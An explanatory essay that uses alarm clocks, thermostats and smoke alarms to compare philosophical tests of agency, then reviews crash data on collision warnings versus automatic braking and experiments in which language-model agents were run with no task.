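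Suppose that from tomorrow, ringing made people sleep more deeply. An alarm clock set for seven would still ring at seven. After oversleeping once or twice, its owner would switch it off, or perhaps set it to ring at bedtime, and manufacturers would start selling clocks as sleeping aids.

A thermostat responds to the room's temperature, which may make it seem more adaptable, but it doesn't respond to how its own switching changes that temperature. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was too cold, even though this made the room colder.

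They add that if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have made a different thermostat. Under their definition, the thermostat is therefore not an agent alone, but it is one together with its *creation process*. They say much the same of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished software generally doesn't, because it no longer learns. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

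Including the creation process in the test helps explain where an alarm clock's purpose comes from, but it makes the test useless for telling tools from agents. A hammer would also pass, because toolmakers would have shaped it differently if nails had been different. Even a rock blocking a pipe would pass if a plumber had picked it, because the plumber would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe. To test whether the clock itself is an agent, we have to leave out its owner and designer, and then nothing remains that would respond if ringing no longer woke anyone.

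*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) leaves out how a machine was created. It treats a machine as an agent if we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs used in solving a kind of decision problem in which the solver sees only part of the situation. But under this approach, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing its surroundings. Cutting the wire to an alarm clock's buzzer would therefore not by itself rule the clock out as an agent. This seems a serious drawback of ignoring how the device was made and what it actually affects.

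The learning wake-up device passes Kenton and colleagues' test on its own. If its owner gets used to birdsong and starts sleeping through it, the device moves on to other sounds. Their method also gives a way to find out what it is adapting *for*, by breaking one link at a time and letting it learn under the new conditions:

- If we disconnect the speaker, the choice of sound affects nothing, and changes in how the owner sleeps should no longer alter the choice. The device was therefore adapting because of what its sounds did.
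- If we jam the mattress sensor, its reading no longer depends on whether the owner wakes. The device should then stop responding to changes in which sounds wake the owner. It was therefore selecting sounds for their effect on the sensor, and waking the owner was only a means to that.

It would count as a success if the owner rolled onto the floor and went on sleeping. The experiments therefore let us find the device's goal without asking the designer, and that goal differs slightly from the one the designer had in mind. If the manufacturer switches off the learning after a month, the device stops being an agent under this definition, even if it keeps playing the same well-chosen sounds.

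*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of the definition under the name "functional agency". A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when those relations change. Neither version requires consciousness. The wake-up device's record of sounds and times is a crude representation of how actions relate to outcomes. An alarm clock stores only the time it is set to ring.

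Orseau and others had earlier proposed counting a system as an agent if we can describe its behaviour more briefly by assuming it has an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this test can't work for a single yes-or-no choice, such as whether to sound a horn, because the description is already as short as it can be. The test may also count a rock as an agent, because it is based only on what a system actually does.

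*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out a gap in Kenton and colleagues' method. An investigator has to distinguish ordinary variables, such as which way the mouse goes, from *mechanism variables*, which describe the rules connecting them, but Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism variable. An investigator who includes mechanism variables in a diagram of a situation may therefore find an agent, while one who leaves them out of a diagram of the same situation finds none. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also describes the method as theoretical rather than practical. Its guarantee of a correct result depends on strong assumptions, among them that agents always choose the best action available and that experimenters can alter every link. The second assumption fails here, because nobody can alter at will how a sleeper responds to the sound of a drill.

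These are serious problems for anyone who wants an automatic procedure for finding agents. They matter less for comparing the two bedside devices, because only one of them would change its behaviour after a week of failures, however we draw the diagram.

### Self-determination: 3 bits for a timer

Another group of researchers has tried to measure how far a system determines its own states. In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008), Bertschinger and colleagues tentatively propose measuring how much information a system's present state gives about its next state, once we know the history of its surroundings. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, use the simplest version, which considers only the present state of the surroundings. We can write it as

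$$A_0 = H(S_{n+1} \mid E_n) - H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n, E_n)$$

where $S_n$ is the system's state at step $n$ and $E_n$ is the state of its surroundings. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The formula subtracts how uncertain we are about the next state when we know both the surroundings and the system's present state from how uncertain we are when we know only the surroundings.

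An example is a timer with eight positions that advances one position at each step, rings at the last, and then starts again. We assume for now that nothing in the room affects the timer or reveals its position.

1. In the long run, the timer spends an eighth of its time in each position.
2. Knowing the state of the room doesn't help us to predict the next position, so our uncertainty is $-8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \log_2 \tfrac{1}{8} = 3$ bits.
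3. Once we know the present position, the next one is certain, so our uncertainty is 0.
4. The timer's score is 3 − 0 = 3 bits.

A smoke alarm with no memory sounds its horn at the next step if there is enough smoke in the chamber at this one. Once we know how much smoke there is, we can predict the horn, so knowing the alarm's present state can't reduce our uncertainty any further. Its score is 0 − 0 = 0 bits. We need to condition on the surroundings because smoke lingers. A horn that is on now will probably be on a second later, and without that condition we would attribute the persistence of the smoke to the alarm.

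Some alarms keep sounding after the smoke has cleared, until someone presses a button. Such an alarm stores whether it has gone off, so it can score up to 1 bit. Many thermostats also have a little memory. If one switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21, then at 20 degrees it stays as it was. Bertschinger's 2009 research report for the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences notes a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory. Ingel and colleagues also found such a relationship, in software trained to copy a repeating pattern of symbols. When they hid the pattern more than half the time, the software had to rely on its memory, and its own state supplied most of the information about its next state.

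However, a thing can have memory without being an agent. Suppose someone keeps a hammer in one of eight drawers. As long as nobody moves it, we can predict its next drawer from its present one, so the hammer also scores 3 bits. (The score would fall to 0 if the measure took in enough history to include the last time someone put the hammer away.) The timer, too, gets its 3 bits without making a choice. Howard Pattee, whose view Tomczyk (2025) describes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, holds that action requires a selection between alternatives, and that anything else is just a sequence of states following one another by law. The timer is an almost pure example of such a sequence.

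A score depends on the surroundings as well as the device. An ordinary clock is meant to keep in step with the day, so anyone who knew exactly where the sun was could predict its next reading without looking at it, and its score would fall to 0. As Albantakis (2021) notes in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, measures like this one, which are based on observed behaviour, are not intrinsic properties of the agent. Albantakis also treats self-determination as separate from agency, which concerns whether a system's own mechanisms determine its actions.

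Alarms are also harder to test because their job is to affect their surroundings. Bertschinger and colleagues say that their measure works well when a system can't affect its surroundings at all. But if the room's history includes the timer's last ring, we can count forward from the ring to predict the timer's next position, so the score falls from 3 bits to 0. When a system fully controls its surroundings, they recommend ignoring the surroundings, which brings the timer's score back to 3 bits. When a system and its surroundings influence each other, as a thermostat and a room do, it may be unclear which of them caused a correlation. They therefore define a causal version of the measure for cases where we know how the parts interact. For example, we could hold the room at 20 degrees, set the thermostat's switch to on, and see whether it stays on.

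Even then, some cases remain difficult, such as a bedside lamp with one button that toggles it on and off. If someone presses the button at a random half of the steps, neither the press nor the lamp's present state alone helps predict its next state, but together they determine it. The lamp scores 1 bit, although a person is doing the switching. Ingel and colleagues suggest that it may be better to count only the *unique* information, which the system's own state provides and its surroundings can't. The lamp would then score 0.

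But unique information doesn't track the pursuit of a goal either, and can fall as an agent gets better at pursuing one. In another experiment, Ingel and colleagues trained a software agent to collect food from the corners of a five-by-five grid. It gained 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for each move, and they defined its state as the corners it was heading for. When food seldom vanished before the agent could reach it, the best policy was always to go after it. By the end of training, the agent's unique information had fallen to 0, because the food's location determined where it headed. The broader autonomy scores fell too, possibly because the best policy leaves less freedom than a poor one.

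### Self-maintenance: who changes the battery?

When its battery runs low, a smoke alarm chirps until somebody replaces the battery. The circuit can detect this threat to its own operation but can only respond by making a noise, which uses up some of the remaining charge. Living things deal with many such threats themselves, and some philosophers and biologists think agency begins with this ability.

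Tomczyk traces the idea to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces its own parts and so keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. The usual example is a bacterium that moves towards higher concentrations of a substance such as glucose. Such a system is minimally autonomous because its own organisation determines how it changes in response to outside events.

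Keeping oneself going can't be sufficient for agency, since a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it. Pattee's requirement of a choice between alternatives is one way to exclude the flame. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, whose account Tomczyk adopts, set three conditions, and a smoke alarm has trouble with all of them:

- *Individuality.* An agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, as a bacterium does by making its own membrane. Whether the battery or the ceiling bracket is part of a smoke alarm depends on its designer.
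- *Asymmetry.* An agent has to be a source of its own activity and change its surroundings to its own advantage. The horn changes what happens in the house, but to the occupants' advantage.
- *Normativity.* An agent has to regulate what it does by norms that arise from its own organisation. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from within the person but are not the person's actions, because they don't serve anything the person values. The alarm's chirp likewise comes from within the alarm, but people set the standard by which it is useful.

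*Naturalising Agent Causation* describes how an organism has to do physical work to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings, keeping differences in energy and chemistry between inside and outside from evening out. A smoke alarm's case and circuit need no such work. If its battery has been flat for a year, a new one will normally get it working again, but feeding a mouse that has gone a year without food will not revive it.

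According to *Naturalizing relevance realization*, organisms can act for their own reasons and on their own behalf because they maintain themselves from within. This would supply what Dretske found missing in machines, since food and poison are relevant to a mouse whether or not anyone is interested in the mouse. A defender of the dependence argument could use this account to argue that no ordinary alarm acts, but not that no machine ever could. Tomczyk thinks non-biological processes could in principle produce this sort of agency.

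Babies can't feed themselves either, and a baby's cry works much as the chirp does, by bringing someone who can help. But the baby's body then digests the milk, grows and repairs its skin, while a smoke alarm only runs down its new battery. A harder case would be the wake-up device on wheels, if it rolled to a charging dock whenever its battery got low. It would then keep itself charged, though it still couldn't repair its worn-out parts. Its designer would presumably have added the wheels so that it could go on waking people, so the norm would still come from the designer.

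However, an agent probably doesn't need to have its own survival at stake. People sometimes sacrifice their lives on purpose, and doing so is clearly an action. A defender of the requirement can reply that only a creature with a life has anything to sacrifice. That may explain how agency arose in organisms, but it doesn't show that a system without a life can't select actions for their effects. The stationary wake-up device selects sounds for their effects, and it would keep selecting them in the same way while its battery ran flat.

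### Alarms as extensions of the people who make them

If people give all these devices their goals, perhaps we should say that people act through them. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, describes a view of this kind that Deborah Johnson developed with several co-authors. On this view, technological artefacts affect the world as extensions of the agency of the people who make and use them, even when those people are far away, as with a system that controls which way a spacecraft points.

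Johnson distinguishes programmed devices from mere tools such as hammers. A programmed device has its designer's intentions built into the way it works, whereas nothing in a hammer specifies the task it is used for. By that standard an alarm clock is a programmed device, since it stores the hour its user chose. Johnson and Noorman also describe devices that "act for" people as a lawyer acts for a client. Such a device works within limits that people have set, without anyone specifying each of its actions.

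They think the comparison with a human representative fails because only the human can be held responsible. A traffic light and a police officer directing traffic perform the same task, but we judge them differently. A factory worker could blame a knocker-up who stayed in bed, but it would be pointless to blame a clock that stopped. In Johnson's view, such a system has only derived intentionality, so people remain responsible for what it does.

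Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* discusses a different approach, from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. They describe agents at a level of abstraction that leaves out where a system came from. At that level, an agent is anything that interacts with its environment, can operate without external influence, and learns from its interactions. A smoke alarm with a fixed threshold does not meet the learning condition, while the wake-up device arguably meets all three. Johnson objects that leaving out the designer omits a central fact about any artificial system, which is that people made it to do something in a human setting.

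Popa takes a position between the two, that AI systems are more than tools because they can pursue goals, but people set those goals through the design. A system may set its own sub-goals, but these serve the goals people gave it. Popa imagines software that monitors users' mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when it is uncertain. Caution is better than accuracy here because the designers wanted people to seek help, a reason that can't be found in the software's calculations alone. Popa concludes that such systems have a kind of agency but not moral agency, and that we should look to the people behind them when something goes wrong.

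Tollon accepts that devices can have effects and act for people, but objects to calling them autonomous. He argues that the word in its engineering sense misdescribes how people develop these systems, and in its moral sense brings in the old dispute about free will. Dropping the word would not affect anything the four tests examine.

Suppose the wake-up device finds, after some weeks, that its owner gets up fastest to the sound of a smoke alarm. It starts playing that sound every morning, and the owner learns to ignore it. If a real fire then breaks out and the owner stays in bed, Johnson and Popa are surely right that nobody should blame the device, because its designers put the sound in the library and made getting up quickly the only measure of success. But it would be odd to say that the designers or the owner used the device to play a smoke alarm at seven o'clock, as a carpenter uses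 a hammer to drive a nail. They chose the goal, but the device selected a way to reach it that none of them had considered.

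## Comparing devices that warn with devices that act

A smoke alarm only warns, so it can't protect an owner who has learned to sleep through the sound. A sprinkler over the bed still could, because it acts on the fire itself. Accident records for both kinds of device help show how much protection depends on somebody responding. Engineers who run chemical plants and refineries have long treated warning and acting as separate jobs.

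### Alarms and shutdowns in a chemical plant

ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in process plants, defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Nick Sands of DuPont, a co-chair of the standard, explains in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* that every alarm requires an operator to take action. Before adding one, engineers ask whether the condition is abnormal, whether the operator needs to respond, and whether there is enough time to do so. If an automatic system has already dealt with the danger and the operator can't prevent anything more, the control room may get only a message, which engineers should display separately from the alarms.

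A household smoke alarm fits this definition if we count the occupants as operators, but an alarm clock does not, because reaching the set time is not abnormal. Of the standard's other types of notification, as listed by the safety consultancy exida, the clock's ring is closest to a "prompt", which requires a timely response but is part of normal operation.

*Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, calls alarms that require no operator action "not meaningful". The bulletin is about which signals deserve an operator's attention, which is a different point from the similar-sounding dependence argument that a machine's output means nothing without people. Under ISA-18.2, too, the condition must require a response, but nobody has to give one, so a signal that sounds while the operator is out of the room is still an alarm.

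Engineers are strict about this because operators can cope with only so many alarms. Old control panels had room for few alarms, and each one cost money. One of Sands's interviewers recalls that after computers replaced the panels, control rooms went from 60 alarms to 6,000. NIH describes "alarm floods", in which alarms arrive so fast that operators miss or ignore important ones. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a set time, as a hush button does at home. When Sands asked people on a course whether they used shelving, 80% raised their hands, but only a few had been trained to do it properly. Some operators shelve an alarm for a whole eight-hour shift.

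An automatic shutdown doesn't need the operator's attention. When a sensor detects a dangerous pressure, for example, the system closes a valve or stops a pump, usually without any human response. Sands says that maintaining alarms therefore involves more training, while maintaining shutdowns involves more testing. People still have to check the shutdown valve beforehand, but they don't usually have to respond correctly in the moment, as they do with an alarm.

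Plants often combine devices that warn with devices that act. An alarm may sound shortly before the shutdown point so that the operator can try to prevent the shutdown. If the shutdown fails, perhaps because a valve sticks, the system raises an alarm of the highest priority. Sands was once in an incident of this kind, and luckily there was time to shut another valve.

Errors also do more harm when a device acts without a person. A false alarm wastes an operator's attention, while a false shutdown stops production and puts stress on the equipment. One very large plant went from two shutdowns a year to fewer than one in five years after engineers installed better valves and three transmitters, and set the system to use the middle of the three readings. Presumably many of the earlier shutdowns had been unnecessary.

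### Collision warnings and automatic brakes

A car's *forward collision warning* alerts the driver when the car is about to hit the vehicle in front, and relies on the driver to brake. *Automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes itself, so although a driver is still present, the system doesn't need the driver to respond.

*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. Most comparisons were between cars with an optional system and cars of the same model without it. The study measured crashes per insured vehicle year and adjusted for other factors that affect crash risk.

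| System | Hitting a vehicle in front | Hitting a vehicle in front, with injuries | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 27% lower | 20% lower | 13% lower |
| Low-speed braking with no warning | 43% lower | 45% lower | 12% lower |
| Warning and braking | 50% lower | 56% lower | 20% higher |

The low-speed system comes closest to removing the driver's response from the comparison. Volvo designed it to work at up to 19 mph and to brake without first warning the driver, so drivers can't have avoided crashes by responding to its warning. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) reports that the system had its largest effect on roads with speed limits of 40 to 45 mph. Cicchino, who worked at the institute, suggested that traffic lights often slow cars on those roads to speeds at which the system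 works.

The rise in being hit from behind may happen because automatic braking gives the following driver less time to stop. The brake lights of the car in front warn that driver, which helps only if the driver responds. But cars with low-speed braking were hit from behind less often, so sudden braking can't be the whole explanation.

The effects of warning and braking can't simply be added together, so the 23-point difference between 27% and 50% doesn't measure the effect of the brakes. The reductions in crashes for warning alone (27%) and low-speed braking (43%) sum to 70%, yet cars with warning and higher-speed braking had only 50% fewer crashes. Presumably the brakes would prevent some of the same crashes that a warned driver would avoid.

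The three groups of cars also differed in other ways. The warning-only figure comes from Fiat Chrysler, Honda, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, and the figure for both systems comes from Acura, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo. Low-speed braking was standard on the Volvos, so part of that analysis compared them with other makes of luxury car. IIHS adds that nearly all the cars with optional systems also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front and may have prevented some crashes.

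*Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking Systems* (Cicchino, 2018) came closer to a fair comparison, because every model in it offered both options. Cars with the warning alone hit vehicles in front 17% less often than cars with neither system, and cars with warning and braking did so 43% less often. The estimates are rough, since the cars with braking had only 236 such crashes. The true reduction could plausibly be 4% to 28% for the warning alone and 25% to 57% for both.

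The two groups of cars differed in their sensors as well as in automatic braking. The warning-only cars used a camera that detected vehicles up to 60 metres ahead and worked only above 25 mph. The cars with automatic braking used radar, sometimes with a camera as well, to detect vehicles up to about 110 metres ahead, and their braking worked even at very low speeds. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from better warnings.

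The buyers differed too. Before adjustment, the crash rate was 29% lower with the warning alone and 51% lower with both systems. Adjusting for factors such as the driver's age, where the car was kept and the type of headlights reduced these figures to 17% and 43%. Cicchino warns that buyers may also have differed in ways the study couldn't adjust for.

### Using crashes from behind as a yardstick

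The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the US government share data. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, describes the 2022 study, which combined police reports from 13 states with equipment records for 47 million vehicles. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer crashes into a vehicle in front than cars with neither, while cars with the warning alone had 16% fewer.

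PARTS had no reliable record of how far each car travelled, so it used crashes in which the car was hit from behind to estimate how much each group was on the road. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{S_e / C_e}{S_u / C_u}$$

where $S$ is the number of crashes in which a car struck the vehicle in front, $C$ is the number in which it was struck from behind, and $e$ and $u$ stand for equipped and unequipped cars. The method assumes that the system doesn't affect how often a car is struck from behind.

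Cicchino's 2017 figures cast doubt on that assumption. Suppose that they also applied to the PARTS cars:

1. A 49% reduction means that the ratio in the formula is 0.51 for cars with warning and braking.
2. If these cars were struck from behind 20% more often, they hit other vehicles at 0.51 × 1.2 = 0.61 times the normal rate, a reduction of 39%.
3. A 16% reduction means that the ratio is 0.84 for cars with the warning alone.
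4. If these cars were struck from behind 13% less often, they hit other vehicles at 0.84 × 0.87 = 0.73 times the normal rate, a reduction of 27%.

The gap between warning and braking would shrink from 33 percentage points to 12. This is only an illustration, and PARTS cites comparisons with actual mileage to support its method. Cicchino (2023), in *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes*, analysed pickups both by this method and by crashes per registered vehicle. The two methods gave similar results for braking, with a 34% reduction by the PARTS method, so the distortion may be small there. They gave different results for warning alone, which had no detectable effect on the total number of rear-end crashes by the PARTS method.

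PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles and again finds a 49% reduction for automatic braking. The effect grew from 46% in the oldest cars to 52% in the newest. Too few newer cars had a warning without braking for PARTS to estimate the effect of warnings separately. As automatic braking becomes standard, cars that depend entirely on the driver's response will be harder to find.

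PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) reports that automatic braking reduced crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%, but those with serious or fatal injuries by only 42%. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed to handle.

The same study compares warnings and action in cars that drift off the road. Cars that only warned the driver about leaving the lane had 2% fewer such crashes (plausible range from 4.7% fewer to 0.5% more), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cars that could also steer back briefly had 5% fewer (plausible range from 3.1% to 7.4% fewer). Because the ranges overlap, it would be wrong to conclude that steering worked and warning did not.

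PARTS has data on which systems a car had when it left the factory, but not on whether they were on at the time of the crash, and it cites research showing that drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features. A system that needs no response from the driver in an emergency may still not help, because the driver may have switched it off months earlier. Acting automatically also doesn't guarantee that a system is effective. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5%.

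### Trucks whose drivers did as well as the brakes

In large trucks, warning the driver seems to work about as well as automatic braking. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) describes Eric Teoh's analysis of 62 trucking companies, whose trucks had about 2,000 crashes over more than 2 billion miles from 2017 to 2019. Trucks with a warning alone ran into other vehicles 44% less often than trucks with neither system, and trucks with automatic braking did so 41% less often.

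IIHS had not expected this. Truck drivers may differ from car drivers, or the companies may have used different versions of the systems. The data came from a video safety programme that recorded what happened on the road, which could have made these drivers quicker to respond to a warning, although the study didn't test this.

The trucks may also have differed in other ways, perhaps because companies assigned them to different routes or drivers, even though Teoh compared trucks from the same companies. Trucks with only a warning had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds, compared with 12% for those with automatic braking, and there is no obvious reason why adding automatic braking would make a truck less safe overall.

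*Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025), a US Department of Transportation summary, also covers the crashes that still happened. Trucks with the warning system gave a warning in only 31% of their rear-end crashes, so in most of them the driver had no warning to respond to. Automatic braking intervened in 43% of the rear-end crashes of trucks equipped with it. When a system did warn or brake, the truck lost more than half its speed before impact.

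The truck results suggest that people can be about as reliable as automatic brakes when they are alert, trained and sitting at the controls, unlike a sleeping household. The results don't show that a warning can work without a human response.

### Smoke alarms and sprinklers

A typical sprinkler has a small glass bulb that bursts when the air around it gets hot enough, releasing the water. Like an alarm, it needs someone to install and maintain it, but it doesn't need anyone to hear it. An alarm sounds with nobody in earshot at roughly 500 English house fires a year, and a sprinkler could have started to put out those fires.

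Comparing death rates in homes with smoke alarms and homes with sprinklers may seem the obvious way to measure the value of acting automatically. It would be misleading for several reasons:

- *The buildings differ.* Homes with sprinklers are likely to be newer, with safer wiring and better fire doors.
- *The devices overlap.* Homes with sprinklers usually have smoke alarms too, so the comparison is between a warning and a warning plus water, as it is for most cars with automatic braking.
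- *The devices respond to different things.* A smoke alarm can detect a smouldering sofa long before the air is hot enough to set off a sprinkler.
- *Some successes go unrecorded.* If an alarm brings someone to the kitchen in time to put a lid on a burning pan, they may never call the fire service. The fires that do reach the records are then worse on average, which makes the alarm look less useful than it was.

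The answer also depends on whether we count deaths or property damage. A family that hears the alarm and leaves may survive a fire that destroys the house. In that case the alarm prevented deaths as well as a sprinkler could have, but it may have done little to limit the damage unless somebody called for help quickly. In an empty house, an alarm that isn't connected to anyone outside can't reduce the damage at all.

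### A beep that warns and a beep that startles

Crash and fire records can help show whether a device needs a human response to achieve its result. A warning alone works only if someone responds, because a sound doesn't stop a car or put out a fire. Automatic braking can prevent at least some crashes without a human response, and the best evidence is the Volvos that braked without warning the driver. Differences between the cars may have affected the 43%, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

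We can't tell from the records whether a signal means anything to the driver. The General Motors warning flashed a red light and either beeped eight times or made the driver's seat vibrate. One driver might have understood that a crash was about to happen and braked. Another might have been startled, looked up from a phone and seen the car in front. Both would avoid the crash, so neither would appear in a police report. The second driver is like a guest who wakes to an unfamiliar alarm clock only because it is loud.

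We also can't tell from the crash records whose aim the device serves. Automatic braking prevents injuries to people in both vehicles, saves insurers money and helps carmakers sell cars. The number of crashes would be the same whichever of these was the reason for installing it. It would also be the same if the car had an aim of its own, but we don't need to assume one to explain the count. If somebody rewired the car so that the signal to brake made it accelerate, a system with fixed rules would keep sending the signal, just as a thermostat would keep switching on a heater that cooled the room.

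## Experiments with AI agents given no task

One way to look for a machine's own aims, which crash records can't show, is to give it no task and watch what it does. An alarm clock with no hour set never rings, but an AI agent has many more options. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have run agents this way.

### Ten cycles and no assignment

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models from four companies, with three runs of ten cycles for each model. In each cycle, the model could use its tools and then write a reply. Software then immediately restarted the model with its full history and the reply as a private note to itself. The tools let the model save, search and delete notes and send messages to a human operator, but not run code. The operator gave minimal answers, and only when a model wrote first.

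Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its own nature | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 | |

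One of o3's projects began with ant colonies. Programmers have long found short routes using simulated ants, in which each ant leaves a trail that attracts others. o3 proposed a second, "negative" trail to mark paths that ants should avoid. It worked out some of the mathematics, designed a simulation and wrote the code. Since it couldn't run the code, o3 checked it line by line and listed four bugs.

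In one of the Gemini runs, the agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start the ninth cycle by writing to the operator about predictability, but it started by reading its saved description of itself. It then revised the experiment to predict only the type of action.

In one run, an Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. It then moved on to Gödel's theorems, chaos theory and theories of consciousness. Near the end, it asked the operator what would count as winning their exchange. The operator replied that it wasn't an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the agent wrote that having few cycles left gave those cycles meaning.

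No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session.

Szeider also gave each model each of the 18 histories and asked it to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Most of these "self-reports" were therefore about text another model had written. GPT-5, o3 and Grok gave their own histories a 1, while Sonnet and Gemini gave theirs 8.3 on average. Yet Grok gave Sonnet's histories 9.3. Ratings that depend this much on which model gives them and which model wrote the text are poor evidence of experience.

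### What people had supplied

A language model normally writes a reply and stops. Szeider's software started the next cycle whatever the reply contained, so every agent had to run for all ten cycles. Running for ten cycles is therefore not evidence of persistence, but the loop doesn't explain what the agents did in those cycles.

The prompt partly explains why 11 of the 18 runs were about the agent itself. It described the model as an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration" that had to choose what to explore, existed in cycles, and had a memory that lasted between them. That description makes a model more likely to write about what it is like to exist in cycles. But all six models received the same prompt, and GPT-5 and o3 responded with projects every time. The difference between them and Opus must come mostly from the models, and so largely from how companies trained them.

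Szeider does not claim that the agents were conscious or self-aware, and uses the names of the three patterns to describe groups of outputs, not states of mind. Szeider considers training on text written by people the most plausible explanation of the behaviour. People have written a great deal about identity and consciousness, including stories about machines that wonder what they are.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) saw the influence of training more clearly. Their software prompted a small model to propose its own tasks and carry them out. Without further guidance, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a palindrome checker, all common programming exercises. It looked through the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same ones. It also repeated tasks that it had failed to record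 as done.

Training can explain why an agent chose ants or leap years as a topic, but that doesn't show that the agent made no choice. People's interests also come from what they have read and heard, as Turing pointed out in reply to Lovelace. Still, because training can influence the choice, an unusual topic is weak evidence that the agent's aim was its own.

In some runs, the operator's replies were interventions that changed what the run produced. The agent that tried to predict itself had first asked what it was for. The operator answered that the purpose was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then picked emergence as its first topic. In the Opus run, the operator questioned a comparison with Gödel's theorems, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead. The operator probably had much less influence on the ant project, since o3 sent only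 two messages across its three runs.

The three models that wrote to the operator most often produced 9 of the 11 runs about the agent itself. Talking to someone may have encouraged the introspection, or introspective text may have led to more questions. Szeider's experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because every agent had an operator who answered.

### A task, a user or only a specific request?

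The runs lacked only a specific request. Nobody told o3 to think about ants, but "explore" is a task, although a very broad one, and the agents did it. They also had an operator, and Szeider was their user because he used them to find out what they would do.

An ordinary alarm clock can't follow an instruction to ring whenever seems best, because someone has to set the hour. Szeider's agents turned a similarly vague instruction into something definite and worked on it for several cycles. This distinguishes them from the clock, but it isn't self-governance, since none of the agents had to reject or revise the aim of exploring. The runs also don't show whether an agent would have changed its project if its actions had had different effects, as the adaptation test requires.

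### Files to work on and nobody to ask

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) describe a larger experiment with no operator. They ran ten models 2,400 times in folders of invented records from four public services, such as a hospital planning its wards. Each folder contained problems that an attentive employee could deal with, such as gaps in the data. Nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it, so a document written on the thirtieth turn couldn't be a response to a new message or file.

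Three of the prompts set no task, and the shortest was "Do what you want." A fourth asked for a short summary of the files. An agent could stop when it liked, and otherwise the run ended after 50 turns or when time ran out. For comparison, Kozachek and Srivastava used 1,000 runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder.

In 80.3% of the runs without a task, the agent wrote no file and carried on until the limit. Agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, often going back to files they had already read. But only 18.7% of the runs produced a document or a task of the agent's own, compared with 16.0% in the nearly empty folder, a difference that could be due to chance. When the prompt asked for a summary, 86.0% of runs produced something, although the agent had read the records in only half of them.

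The busy agents in Szeider's experiment are therefore not typical of models without a task. Both experiments included Claude Sonnet 4. With Szeider's loop and prompt, it investigated itself and wrote to the operator about eight times a run. In the experiment with public-service folders, when it produced anything, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. The prompts, the tools and the option of stopping all differed, so we can't tell which of them caused the change in behavior.

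Small changes in the prompt's wording also had large effects. In the college folder, when the prompt was "Do what you want," Qwen2.5-7B wrote in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. One rewording reduced this to 0% and another raised it to 100%. Each figure comes from only 10 or 15 runs, but the differences make it hard to talk about what a model does "by itself".

Kozachek and Srivastava acknowledge that their agents could not ask anyone a question. In 32.4% of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, and many of these runs presumably counted as idle. An employee in an empty office might also do nothing until someone arrived.

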